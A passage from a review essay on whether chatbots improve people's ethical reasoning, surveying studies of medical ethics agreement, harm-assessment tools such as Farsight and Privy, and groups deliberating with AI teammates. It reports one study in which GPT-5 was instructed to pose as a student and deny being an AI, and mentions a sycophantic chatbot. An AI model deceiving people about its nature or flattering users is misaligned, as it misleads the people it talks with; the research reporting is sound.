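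Physicians and models agreed 57.9 percent of the time, so a physician was about as likely to agree with a model as with another physician. The models' answers were therefore not unusual by the profession's standards. However, a second opinion would differ from the first only about 23 percent of the time if both came from models, compared with about 44 percent if both came from physicians.

These figures come from a small group of physicians, and the models wrote both the questions and the possible answers, which may have suited the way they divide up a problem. Agreement can also be lower on other questions. The five models Mitsuyama and colleagues tested split on nearly half of the medical cases.

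Soffer and colleagues see some merit in the models' agreement, which they think could make models useful as consultants that apply established principles consistently. Patients have a reasonable claim to the same treatment whichever doctor they see. If physicians disagree because some don't know the rules on consent, a tool that gives them all the correct rule is an improvement.

But Soffer and colleagues also consider value pluralism, the view that several conflicting values can be equally fundamental, so two physicians can disagree without either being mistaken. In one of their examples, a teenager asks a doctor for confidential advice about sexual health. All the models maintained strict confidentiality, but some of the physicians would have made an exception if the patient or somebody else was at risk. Someone who asked all three models for a verdict could conclude that the question was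 settled, without hearing the concern that divides doctors.

Even when a question has a right answer, agreement on an answer is good evidence that it is right only if people reached it independently. Suppose three doctors each have a 70 percent chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 78 percent of the time. If they all learned from the same textbook and make the same errors, the majority will be right only 70 percent of the time, no more often than one doctor alone. Models trained on much the same text are probably closer to the doctors who shared a textbook.

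*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an older program that had a stricter version of this problem. It learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on sample cases and needed one definite answer for each, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Language models don't have this limitation, and a user can ask one why a competent doctor might reject its verdict. For somebody thinking a case through, that answer is usually more useful than a consensus because it gives them a consideration to weigh. Soffer and colleagues measured which answers the models chose, but not how well the models could explain the other side.

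### Undecided people and decisive models

A 2026 study of kidney allocation found less indecision in models than in people. When two patients have almost equal claims to a kidney, someone still has to choose, but a firm recommendation hides how close the case is.

A model's indecision can also be invisible to the user. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes asking two models 1,000 times whether to pull a lever in the trolley problem, killing one person to save several. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5 percent of the time and no 30.7 percent, and it avoided a clear answer in 26.1 percent of its replies. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, answered yes 99.2 percent of the time. A person who is torn can say so, but someone who asked GPT-4o once would probably get a clear yes or no, with no sign that the next reply might be the opposite.

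Models can also make moral differences look sharper than people find them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models were asked to predict how people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated with the average ratings of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better, and bad acts as worse, than people did. If a chatbot's analysis exaggerates in the same way, it will make a hard choice look easier than it is.

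### Judging an answer and using it

The judges in these studies read about other people's problems. Terwiesch and Meincke would have liked to ask the people who wrote to "The Ethicist", but the letters were anonymous, so they asked judges to imagine having the dilemma themselves. None of these comparisons tested whether people analysed a dilemma better after reading the advice than before.

Ratings are a poor substitute for that test. A judge might give a 6 to an answer that confirms what they already thought and a 3 to one that raises an objection they can't stop thinking about. The nurse could learn more from a friend's clumsy question about who will cover the night shift than from a polished page about loyalty and honesty. Judges would probably also reward an answer for being so complete that it leaves the reader nothing to work out, while Vallor would worry that the reader had missed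 the practice of working it out.

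## Experiments on individuals who reason with and without a chatbot

The simplest way to test whether a chatbot improves people's own reasoning is to have some people analyse a dilemma with a chatbot and others without one, then compare what they write. Very few researchers have done exactly this for ethical dilemmas. Most of the evidence on individuals comes from studies of software that helps product designers work out whom their products could harm, which is a narrower task but uses the same steps of listing stakeholders and consequences.

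### A product defect with AI forbidden, optional or required

The most direct test is the pilot study by Choi, who recruited 30 people online for a task of about 12 minutes. They imagined being a middle manager who finds out that the company hasn't fully told customers about a product defect. Some customers may already have been harmed, but the company fears lawsuits, refunds, a falling share price and job losses. Choi barred ten people from using AI, let another ten use it if they wished, and required the other ten to consult a chatbot before writing their final answers. Choi excluded one person in the last group who didn't consult one.

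Everyone answered the same five questions: what the company should do, which stakeholders to consider, what someone could say against their position, what the risks were, and whether there were alternative ways to view the problem. Three coders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. For counterarguments, an answer received one point for each of seven categories it mentioned, such as money, reputation or incomplete evidence. For perspectives, the coders scored only the answers about alternative ways to view the problem, giving one point for each of 11 viewpoints mentioned, such as those of customers, the law or engineering. Repeating a category earned no extra points.

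| | AI forbidden | AI optional | AI required |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Average perspectives | 0.87 | 0.87 | 2.30 |
| Standard deviation | 0.61 | 0.67 | 1.72 |
| Average counterarguments | 1.47 | 1.53 | 1.96 |

The groups differed significantly in the perspectives they considered (*p* = .012, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 80 times). The effect size between the AI-required group and each of the other two was large, at about 1.1. The groups did not differ significantly in counterarguments, and most people in every group wanted the company to tell its customers. Choi tentatively concludes that AI may broaden the perspectives people consider without changing their verdicts.

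The finding about verdicts has little support, because Choi deliberately picked a dilemma on which most people would agree. If nearly everyone already favours disclosure, a chatbot can change few verdicts. Choi adds that such a one-sided case may also have left people with few plausible counterarguments to find. The difference in counterarguments between the AI-required and AI-forbidden groups was a *d* of nearly 0.4, which could matter in practice, but 19 people are far too few to detect an effect of that size. The study therefore doesn't show that chatbots broaden perspectives without affecting counterarguments.

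People without AI averaged 0.87 perspectives, but this score counted only their answers to a question about alternative views and ignored their answers to the question about stakeholders. Somebody who listed customers, employees and shareholders as stakeholders, and then wrote "no" when asked about alternative views, scored zero. The average therefore doesn't show that people without AI could hardly think of one party to the case. It measures how they answered one rather abstract question, which is only a small part of breadth.

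The coding rules also favoured answers that named perspectives over answers that proposed actions. "An engineer would see a design fault, and a regulator would see a failure to report it" earns two points, while "The company could recall the product now and avoid losing far more money later" earns none, although a manager might find it more useful. Choi reasonably wanted to stop long, solution-filled answers from scoring highly just for their length. But legal, regulatory and technical viewpoints are headings that fit almost any corporate dilemma, and chatbots readily produce them, so some of the extra breadth may be generic structure.

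Choi also recruited the three groups separately instead of assigning people to them at random. People who finish a task that requires them to use a chatbot and paste in the conversation may be more diligent than average, or more comfortable with analytical writing. Choi collected no information on age, education or occupation that could rule this out. Of the seven people in the AI-optional group who said how they had used AI, six hadn't used it and one had used it as a discussion partner. That group was nearly a second group without AI, and it had the same average as the first, which is a small reassurance that separate recruitment doesn't always produce a difference. But it provides almost no evidence about voluntary use, except that permission alone doesn't get people to open a chatbot.

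The AI-required group had nine people, and their scores varied much more than those in the other groups, so a few high scorers could account for much of the gap. Allowing for the unequal spread, the true difference from the AI-forbidden group could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 2.8 perspectives.

The hardest problem is that a perspective in a participant's answer may have come from the chatbot. Choi told participants to write in their own words, but anyone can rephrase "consider the regulatory angle" without thinking about regulators. Everyone in the AI-required group had to submit their first exchange with the chatbot, so researchers could check how many of the participants' perspectives were already in its reply. That check wouldn't show whether participants understood the perspectives they borrowed. Testing their understanding would require giving them a second dilemma without the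 chatbot.

### Two kinds of comparison group

A chatbot used as a framework gives people a set of headings and a model that fills them in. Suppose people analysing the nurse's dilemma find three good considerations unaided, five with a printed checklist, and six with a chatbot. An experiment that compares the chatbot with unaided deliberation will show a gain of three considerations, although the checklist alone would have produced two of them. Only a comparison with the checklist isolates the model's contribution, which in this example is one consideration.

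Both comparisons are useful, depending on what the chatbot would replace. The relevant gain is three for the nurse if she would otherwise think the matter over alone, and one for a teacher who could hand out the Markkula Center's framework for free.

Choi's study sits somewhere between the two. All three groups had instructions to think about different stakeholders, counterarguments, risks and alternative perspectives, and then answered questions that covered the same list, so the people without AI also had a short checklist. If the difference in perspectives is real, it appeared even though everyone had that checklist, which makes it a little more impressive than a gain over people with no guidance.

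### Confidence after a values exercise

*Implementing generative AI chatbots as a decision aid for enhanced values clarification* (2024) reports an experiment with 70 university students in a business ethics course. The students did values clarification exercises, in which they worked through moral dilemmas to identify what they value. One group did the exercises with ChatGPT and the other did conventional ones. Afterward, the ChatGPT group was more confident in their ethical decisions and in their ability to make them. They also had less decisional conflict, which is the feeling of being torn or unsure about a choice.

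These are reasonable aims for a values exercise, but neither confidence nor decisional conflict measures the quality of reasoning. If the nurse hasn't noticed that suspending her colleague would leave one person in charge of 30 residents, reporting the colleague may seem an easy decision. Once she notices, her reasoning will have improved, but she should feel more torn. Another nurse might feel torn only because she hasn't worked out what worries her, so a drop in conflict would be a good sign. A questionnaire can't distinguish her from someone whom a chatbot has talked out of a justified doubt. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot also made people surer of themselves.

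Researchers need an independent score of students' written analyses to interpret a rise in the students' confidence. If ChatGPT helps students reason, confidence should rise most among those whose analyses improved.

### Farsight and a written guide

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *FARSIGHT*, describe a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions for a language model. Such people seldom think about harm. When the researchers interviewed ten of them at Google, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said that they usually considered it while writing instructions. Farsight therefore runs alongside their work and starts without a request:

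1. It compares the user's instructions with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and shows a warning if some are similar.
2. If the user clicks on the warning, a sidebar opens with the relevant reports and a few uses and harms that a language model has suggested.
3. If the user wants to go further, the model summarises the application and the user corrects the summary.
4. The model suggests uses for the application, then stakeholders for each use, then harms to each stakeholder, all laid out as a branching tree.

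In the last step, the user can edit, delete or add to any branch and rate how severe each harm is. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, has the warning and the sidebar but no tree.

The study compared Farsight with a written guide that combined a four-step exercise from Microsoft with a list of 20 categories of harm. Twenty-eight people at Google used the guide for one application and one of two versions of Farsight for another, in varying order. They found about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide, a very large effect (*d* of about 1.5). Participants using the guide were also told to consider uses, stakeholders and harms, so those headings alone can't explain the difference.

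But the count included harms that the model wrote and the user selected. Selecting a suggested harm is much faster than writing one, so the four extra harms may partly reflect speed. Wang and colleagues told people to keep only harms they agreed with and would report to their own colleagues, which at least required them to judge each one.

They also report that the harms were of similar quality. Seven raters, who didn't know which tool had produced which harm, scored each harm's likelihood and severity, and the scores didn't differ significantly between tools. But this is weak evidence, because the raters hardly agreed with each other, and a real difference in either direction could easily have gone undetected. Their average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, barely better than chance. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's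 reputation, and three raters scored its likelihood as 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale.

The study's best evidence comes from a test without the tools. All 42 participants first listed the harms of an email summariser on their own. They then used Farsight, Farsight Lite or the guide to examine software that detects toxic language, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser on their own. They had no model to copy from in this last task, so any extra harms they listed were their own. Participants who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms than they had at the start, those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer.

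Before using a tool, most people began by considering technical failures, such as an inaccurate summary. Afterwards, more of them began by asking who would use the software and for what. The written guide also produced this shift, but Farsight produced a larger one. Farsight also had the largest effect on whether people considered indirect stakeholders and harms that lead to further harms. One participant planned to keep thinking through uses, stakeholders and harms in that order.

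Participants seem to have learned some of this by puzzling over odd suggestions. One of Farsight's suggestions was that a human resources department might use the toxicity detector to screen job applicants, and participants tried to work out how. One realised that the software might wrongly reject people from under-represented groups and so damage the company's efforts to hire them. Another combined two of the suggested uses, content moderation and recruitment by hate groups, and concluded that moderators might face death threats. Counting perspectives doesn't capture how these participants built on the model's suggestions. Other suggestions were unhelpful. For example, several participants saw no use in the idea that scammers might use a maths tutor to explain investment schemes.

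The retest supports only limited conclusions. It came straight after the session with the tool, and the summarisers involved were very similar. Each group had only 14 people, and Wang and colleagues tested whether each group had changed but did not test the groups against each other. Three people who used the guide listed fewer harms afterwards than before, possibly because the guide had tired them, so fatigue may explain some of the gap. Still, the Farsight groups did better on their own afterwards than they had at the start. This suggests that using a model did not make them passive straight away, though moral deskilling could still set in later.

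### Privy and a template with the same steps

Besides lacking a model, the written guide had different steps and a different list of harms from Farsight. In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed most of these other differences by building two versions of a privacy assessment with the same steps. Users described a product, listed its intended and unintended uses, and worked out what it must be able to do and which data it needed. They then picked the most important privacy risks from 12 types, explained how each could arise and who it would harm, and planned how to reduce them. One version was a document to fill in, while in the other GPT-4.1 offered suggestions along the way.

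Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 12 practitioners, none of them privacy experts, to each version. Each practitioner assessed one of two fictional products: software that summarises online meetings or a feature for choosing who sees a social media post. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports from 1 to 6 without knowing which version the practitioners had used.

| Experts' average rating | Template | With GPT-4.1 |
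|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 4.06 | 5.09 |
| The risk is severe | 4.49 | 5.46 |
| The plan addresses the risk | 3.35 | 4.37 |
| The plan is tailored to the product | 3.46 | 4.96 |
| The plan is practical | 3.42 | 4.42 |

Every difference was significant. The largest in the table, a point and a half, was in how well the plan was tailored to the product. People with a model wrote less generic plans than people who had only fixed headings, which is the opposite of what the complaint about generic analyses would predict.

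To help with the plans, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 ask questions without proposing solutions, such as how the product could let people limit or delete the data it collects. The template had three fixed questions, about making users aware of a risk, motivating them to deal with it and enabling them to do so. Questions written for the specific case may therefore work better than fixed ones, but the experiment can't confirm this, because the practitioners with GPT-4.1 also started their plans from better-described risks.

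This is the strongest evidence so far that a model adds something to a framework, but it only concerns the reports practitioners produced. Some practitioners copied the model's descriptions of risks into their assessments unchanged, so the experts were partly rating GPT-4.1's work. The experts also found the risks in that group's reports more clearly described, which may reflect the model's prose as much as the practitioners' understanding. Adding a group of reports written by GPT-4.1 alone would show how much the practitioners contributed, and having the practitioners assess a third product without help would show what they had learned.

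Had Lee and colleagues only asked the practitioners, they would have concluded that the model made no difference, because both groups found their version about equally useful and gave it about 76 out of 100 for usability. The practitioners were also optimistic about their plans, which they judged effective for 78 percent of the risks across both versions. The experts' average rating for the same question was 3.86, just short of "slightly agree". Users' opinions of their own work can differ from experts' ratings, which is why the students' increased confidence in the values exercise is hard to interpret.

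Several people who used the GPT-4.1 version worried about relying on it too much. One came up with ideas before looking at the suggestions, to avoid bias. Another stopped to check that the report still included the risks they had thought most important beforehand. A third feared that less experienced colleagues would accept suggestions that looked good at a glance. These participants were volunteers talking aloud in front of a researcher, and someone completing an assessment when tired or rushed may be less careful.

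As a remedy, one of them suggested hiding the model's questions until users had written down their own ideas. This is close to Lara and Deckers's Socratic design, in which the user answers first. It would also give researchers a record of what each person had thought of before the model contributed. The same participant complained of having come up with most of the plan without much help from Privy, which counts in the tool's favour for anyone worried about deskilling.

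### Studies with no comparison, or with AI on both sides

*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to list possible uses of facial recognition. For each use, GPT-4 identified who would operate the system and who would be subject to it, then classified the risk under the European Union's AI Act. The 138 uses covered 96 percent of those the researchers found in a review of 97 papers. Twenty-five practitioners judged the results. By majority vote, compliance experts agreed with 94.5 percent of the risk classifications.

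That figure is almost worthless as evidence about human reasoning. The experts saw the model's classification and its justification before giving their own, and Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that some may simply have gone along with it. Agreement among the experts was only moderate (a kappa of 0.49), which suggests that many cases were hard, and people are most tempted to accept a ready-made answer when a case is hard. The model classified one use, identifying suspects in recorded video, as high-risk, but two experts thought the law should forbid it and a third thought the risk was low. If half of the experts had classified each use before seeing the model's answer, the study could have distinguished the model's accuracy from its influence on the experts.

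The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the list improved anybody's analysis of risk. Among the practitioners, compliance experts liked that the list included uses they wouldn't have thought of. Developers were less enthusiastic. One found it a strain to imagine so many cases, and another explained that developers usually start from a use and work backwards, treating risks as an afterthought.

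Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, had a comparison group, but both groups read stories that a language model had written about harms from AI. One group read plain stories, and the other read concrete, surprising ones, such as one about a disabled employee whose lift keeps breaking down because maintenance software has learned that few people use it. Among the 29 practitioners, those who read the vivid stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read the plain ones, and found about five times as many new categories of harm. The experiment didn't test whether AI is better than a checklist, but it does show that two sets of AI-written material can differ greatly in how much thinking they provoke, so a weak result for one chatbot shouldn't count against all chatbots.

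Nahar and colleagues also spent months observing a company that had given its data scientists templates for ethical assessment. People ignored them, or filled them in afterwards to satisfy a client. One data scientist skipped the fairness section and completed only the part she needed for her immediate task. Participants in an experiment will usually fill in every box when a researcher is watching. Experiments that compare a model with a checklist may therefore overestimate how well checklists work in the workplace and underestimate the model's advantage there.

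### Larger trials and later tests

The studies with the best comparisons are small. The largest relevant trial, by Chatterji, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), used a business task rather than an ethical dilemma, but it has the right design for this question. It randomly assigned 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan to receive access to ChatGPT, training in causal reasoning, both or neither. The researchers could therefore measure the separate effects of the model and of a method of reasoning, as well as their combined effect.

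OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of the students' work. Renda, in *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, adds that the training was the main reason their ideas became more diverse, and that ChatGPT neither increased nor reduced this diversity. OpenAI collaborated on the research and employs Chatterji, which is a possible source of bias, although the result about diversity does not favor its product.

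If the same held for ethics, the framework would broaden people's reasoning and the model would improve how they express it. Choi's result suggests otherwise, since everyone had the same prompts but only the people who used AI had more perspectives. The two results don't directly conflict, because an unconventional business idea isn't the same as an additional viewpoint on a dilemma, and the Bocconi task had well-defined standards for good work, which a moral dilemma lacks. But the Bocconi study randomly assigned over a thousand students, while Choi's compared 29 people in separately recruited groups, so Choi's finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

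An experiment on ethical reasoning could give participants a chatbot, a printed checklist, both or neither. Suppose they find three considerations unaided, five with the checklist, six with the chatbot and six with both. The chatbot then adds three considerations for unaided people but only one for people who already have the checklist, so most of its benefit would come from supplying headings, which the checklist also does. If people with both found eight, the chatbot would be contributing something that the checklist doesn't.

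Such a trial would also have to check whether the considerations are correct. *Heterogeneous Debate Engine* (2026) reports a pilot in which 22 students each considered the trolley problem with one of four AI systems. One system presented Kant as defending the decision to pull the lever, which contradicts his views, and none of the students noticed. A student who repeated this error would appear to have considered another perspective. The pilot had no group without AI, and five to seven students used each system, so it can't show whether people working from a textbook would have made fewer mistakes.

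Retests without the tool are even rarer. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot and judged moral dilemmas alone two weeks later, but the experiment concerned their verdicts, and everyone had used a chatbot. Rahman and colleagues' experiment on thinking partners concerns people's values, and *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* is about groups. Wang and colleagues retested people within the same session and recommend a longer study.

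Research on teaching shows that this is feasible. *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students* describes a four-week module, based partly on discussing dilemmas, that researchers randomly assigned to some groups of students. Students who took it had better ethical judgement about AI at the end (*d* = 0.75) and kept part of the gain four weeks later. The other students continued with their normal coursework, so even this study doesn't show how much a printed checklist would have achieved.

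## Experiments on groups that deliberate with and without a chatbot

Comparing a chatbot with a person thinking alone is a fairly weak test of the chatbot. If the nurse discussed her dilemma with the other staff, one of them might know that the home had cut the sleeping colleague's hours. Another might say that they would have to cover the night shifts after a suspension. Other people bring their own knowledge and interests, and they can object when somebody misdescribes their position.

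The nurse could try to imagine what they would say, but that may not help much. *Perspective Mistaking*, by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, reports 25 experiments on whether telling people to adopt someone else's perspective helps them understand that person. It concludes that accurate understanding requires getting the other person's perspective from them rather than imagining it. Epley's *Be Mindwise* advises doing this by asking and listening.

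### What people gain from discussing a case

Some hospitals and care homes organise discussions of this kind. *Defining and categorizing outcomes of Moral Case Deliberation (MCD)* describes moral case deliberation as healthcare staff discussing a difficult situation from their own practice, with a trained facilitator and a structured method. The method can closely resemble what people ask a chatbot to do. One American intensive care unit goes through the facts, the ethical question, the stakeholders, the options and a re-evaluation, much like the Markkula Center's five steps. A group without AI may therefore still have an ethical framework.

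*Impact of moral case deliberation in healthcare settings* (Haan, van Gurp and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 25 studies of these meetings. Participants often said that they understood their colleagues' reasons better and saw more sides of a case. In one study, nurses learned to raise concerns more effectively and doctors responded to them sooner. But most of this evidence is self-reported, and in several studies participants hardly changed their opinions about the case. The review also includes a controlled study of Swedish psychiatric staff, whose title states that ethics rounds "do not improve the handling of ethical issues".

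Later research has not always filled the gap. In *Field-Testing the Euro-MCD Instrument*, hundreds of Swedish, Norwegian and Dutch staff rated possible outcomes of the meetings, and more than 69 percent considered every one of them quite or very important. These ratings show which outcomes staff value but not whether the meetings produced them.

In *To debate or not to debate?*, Amar-Gavrilman and Bentwich (2022) filmed 24 ethics sessions with 44 medical students in four groups and analyzed what the students said instead of asking them how the sessions went. In one group, the students chose to be "for" or "against" before they knew the case, argued that side whatever they believed, and then discussed the case freely. Over the year, this group's median number of remarks with at least three signs of critical thinking, such as justifying a proposal or linking it to a fact, rose from 14.5 to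 29. Nine of its 11 students increased their number of such remarks, compared with four or five in each of the other groups.

Uncritical remarks also became slightly more common in the debating group, so part of both increases may reflect the students talking more. Only one group debated throughout, and it had its own facilitator, so the study can't separate the effect of debating from the effects of the particular students and facilitator. The results do suggest that a group's reasoning depends on how the discussion is organised, so an AI that improves a casual chat between strangers might add nothing to a well-run debate.

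### A hidden AI teammate

The human groups in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* were much closer to the casual chat. The researchers recruited 217 university students online and put them in 93 groups. Each group had ten minutes to agree on how to program a self-driving car that has one passenger and is about to hit ten pedestrians. The car can swerve and kill the passenger, stay on course and kill the pedestrians, or choose between the two at random.

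Some groups had three students, and the others had two students and GPT-5, which posed as the third. GPT-5 was instructed to write casually, make small spelling mistakes and deny being an AI, and only about a quarter of its teammates identified it as one. A supportive version praised its teammates' suggestions, asked what they thought and encouraged agreement. A contrarian version challenged or dismissed what they said.

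| | Three students | Two students, supportive AI | Two students, contrarian AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 31 | 29 | 33 |
| Share of claims with a reason or qualification | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Words about care and harm | 7.8% | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| Movement between moral themes (higher means more) | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Estimated chance of changing one's choice | 17% | 21% | 30% |

Students with the supportive AI backed up or qualified more of their claims than students in the all-human groups. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = .028) and equivalent to a *d* of about 0.4, but the finding is not secure because the *p*-value isn't corrected for testing two AI conditions. Doubling it to correct for this gives .056, just above the usual threshold of .05. The contrarian AI made practically no difference.

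The supportive AI may have helped because questions like "What do u think?" prompt people to explain themselves, though a friendly student could ask them too. The contrarian result is weak evidence about the value of disagreement, because that AI was instructed to be blunt and occasionally indifferent ("whatever"), not to give good counterarguments. The medical students who debated had to find reasons for their side, which is a much more useful kind of opposition.

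The researchers also conclude that the contrarian AI modestly broadened the students' moral framing. They counted words associated with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and the clearest change was a small increase in words about care. But care was already by far the most common concern in every condition, so mentioning it more barely widens the range. The researchers also analyzed which concerns appeared alongside which kinds of claims. This linked the contrarian groups' reasons to care, fairness and loyalty, but these groups' overall pattern did not differ significantly from that of the all-human groups.

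On another measure, groups with an AI moved between moral themes 27 to 36 percent less than all-human groups did. The researchers mostly describe this as better focus, but acknowledge that it may be a sign of premature agreement. Moving less would help a group that keeps wandering off the subject, but it would hurt one that has discussed only the number of deaths and has yet to ask what is owed to the car's passenger.

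Neither AI clearly changed the students' verdicts. About a fifth of the students changed their choice after the discussion, and their initial choice was the best predictor of whether they did. Those who had wanted the car to choose at random were the most likely to switch, and those who had wanted it to swerve were the least likely. The estimates for the three conditions are too imprecise to rule out an effect of the contrarian AI. The students also wrote justifications before and after the discussion. The complexity of the later ones did not differ significantly between conditions, so any gain from the supportive AI did not visibly carry over to what they wrote alone.

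All these comparisons are hard to interpret because the AI took a student's place. The groups with an AI had one fewer student to contribute knowledge and objections, which could explain why they covered fewer themes. Two people also have more room to explain themselves than three, particularly if the third participant keeps encouraging them. The gain with the supportive AI could come from its encouragement, the smaller number of people, or both. Pairs of students without an AI would have helped separate these explanations, as would groups in which a human followed the supportive instructions.

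### An AI added to a full group

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, added an AI to groups of three people. In the larger of their two studies, 675 people divided a real donation budget over three rounds. In each round, the groups chatted for five minutes about three charities, and then each member proposed a division of the money. One round had no AI. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the discussion, and in the remaining round it stepped in when it detected a problem, such as people agreeing without giving reasons.

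Neither version significantly increased agreement within the groups. Agreement is a poor test of reasoning, since a good objection can make a group agree less. The groups also had a reason to agree, because closer agreement gave their choices more weight in the final donation, and most agreed closely anyway. In a rough check on the reasoning itself, people used words such as "because" and "therefore" at similar rates however the researchers had instructed the AI.

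Participants nevertheless preferred the rounds with an AI, and many explained that it made sure everyone was heard. But in the transcripts, members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than without the AI, and the three people together wrote about 14 messages instead of 15. With the version that stepped in, people also gave 5.5 percentage points less of the money to the Global Fund for Women than they did without an AI. Parisi and colleagues suspect that the AI gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them.

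### Students and agents with different ethical outlooks

Researchers can also give an AI teammate a moral outlook. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) put 45 science and engineering students into 15 groups of three. Three characters played by GPT-4o joined each group, and the students knew that these characters were AI. One was a social welfare student who cared most about people at risk of exclusion, one was a philosophy student who emphasised duties and worst cases, and one was an engineering student who emphasised practicality. Another AI chaired the discussion.

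The groups discussed an invented contact lens that records what its wearer sees. They went through four stages of 10 to 15 minutes each:

1. identifying the stakeholders, including indirect and excluded ones
2. writing reviews of the lens from the point of view of an assigned stakeholder
3. identifying the most pressing problems
4. proposing solutions

Afterwards, the students rated their own ethical sensitivity much higher than before, with effect sizes of 1.43 for awareness of ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences. But they did this by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". Someone who has just spent an hour listing consequences will probably agree more strongly, whether or not they would notice an ethical problem that nobody pointed out. Bebeau's recorded dramas test whether students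 notice such problems, instead of relying on self-ratings.

The study also had no group without AI. The four stages, which come from *Judgment Call*, an existing game for human teams, may have produced the whole gain, or the conversation with two other students may have. Seo and colleagues explain that a fair comparison is hard to design. Three students without agents would be a smaller group, and six students would differ from three students and three agents in too many ways at once. The difficulty is real, but the first comparison would still help a teacher with three students decide whether to add agents, and the second would help a teacher with six decide whether to split them into two groups with agents or keep them together.

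The students' ratings of each other and of the agents are more revealing.

| Average rating out of 4 | Other students | Social welfare agent | Philosophy agent | Engineering agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the discussion | 3.31 | 2.99 | 3.03 | 2.91 |
| Creative or unexpected ideas | 3.06 | 2.28 | 2.34 | 2.39 |
| Influence on the rater's thinking | 3.18 | 2.78 | 2.74 | 2.71 |

Students rated each other significantly higher than every agent on all three measures. The gap was widest for creative or unexpected ideas, even though the system uses different outlooks to supply them. Prejudice against the agents may explain some of the difference. When the social welfare agent proposed putting an LED in the lens, one student lost trust in it, but admitted that the same mistake from a human social welfare student would have been understandable.

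The students also had better reasons for their low ratings. They complained that the agents accepted nearly everything, whatever outlook they were supposed to have, and offered ideas without the reasoning behind them. One student reacted to such ideas with "oh, okay" and moved on. An agent that represents duty adds very little to the discussion beyond naming duty as a consideration if it never tells people they are violating one.

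Some of the agents' contributions did make students think. One student had listed the lens company's data manager as a stakeholder without much thought. When an agent asked what he meant, he worked out that a data manager could misuse people's recordings. The question led him to a consideration of his own, much as Lara and Deckers hoped their Socratic assistant would. Another student kept wondering whether a solution would satisfy the social welfare agent, and so kept looking for ones that included marginalised people.

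The agents also drew attention away from the other students. Of the 74 questions that students asked, 59 went to agents, or about 80 percent. Choosing at random would have sent 60 percent to agents, since each student could ask three agents but only two people. Students found it less awkward to question an AI because it could not take offence. When an agent and another student shared a view, one student would ask the agent about it, and got only about 80 percent of the answer he or she wanted. If a chatbot makes it easier to avoid asking the person who holds a view, the group loses some of what makes discussion a strong standard.

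### Whether a simulated stakeholder can stand in for a real one

None of the people in these groups had a personal stake in the lens or the car. The students who wrote reviews as a stakeholder were imagining that person's view, and the agents were in effect doing the same. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) takes the use of imagined stakeholders furthest. Its system starts with a few roles, such as developers, users and regulators, and a model playing each role names others whom the technology affects. Once the list is long enough, the simulated stakeholders suggest risks and pass them to those they are connected to, who add more. The system can then favour risks raised by stakeholders who link otherwise separate groups. For a companion chatbot, a simulated parent raised the risk of a user relying on it too much and failing to develop real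 relationships.

Zhou and colleagues compared the results with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had thought of in workshops. Only 108 of these (44 percent) matched anything the simulated stakeholders or two simpler AI systems had produced. Experts judged the risks favoured by the network to be more novel than those from the simpler systems. But this comparison used only the matched risks, which practitioners had also thought of, so it can't show that simulated stakeholders find risks people miss.

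A second experiment provides better evidence, because the simulation gave people only a starting point and they did the rest of the reasoning themselves. Forty chatbot users, in 11 teams, brainstormed the risks of a companion chatbot and traced their consequences in three steps. Six teams began with a list of risks from the simulation, and five with an equally long list from the practitioners. The teams with the simulation's list came up with an average of 21.1 risks, and the others with 15.6. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate risks, so the whole difference was in the later consequences. With so few teams, one or two prolific ones could account for much of the gap.

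Zhou and colleagues recommend using it only in this way. They warn that simulated stakeholders lack the lived experience and authority of the people they represent, and may caricature marginalised groups. They also insist that organisations must not give regulators the output in place of evidence from real stakeholders.

The nurse's dilemma shows why these limits are hard to remove with a better model. A chatbot playing the nurse's colleague could plausibly say that she is exhausted and afraid of losing her job, as many people in her position would be. It could not reveal that the home had cut the colleague's hours unless the nurse already knew and had typed it in. A simulation may do nearly as well as a real person at raising objections that almost anyone in a role would raise, and it is available at any hour. But it can't supply facts that only one person knows, and, as in Cooper and Velásquez's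 simulated debates, its agreement is not that person's consent.

A simulation can still help people decide whom to involve. Zhou and colleagues suggest that if a simulated mental health advocate raises the most serious risks, the organisers have a good reason to recruit a real one. The nurse could ask a chatbot whom she has forgotten to consult, and then talk to those people.

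## Whether a chatbot's choice of considerations steers the user

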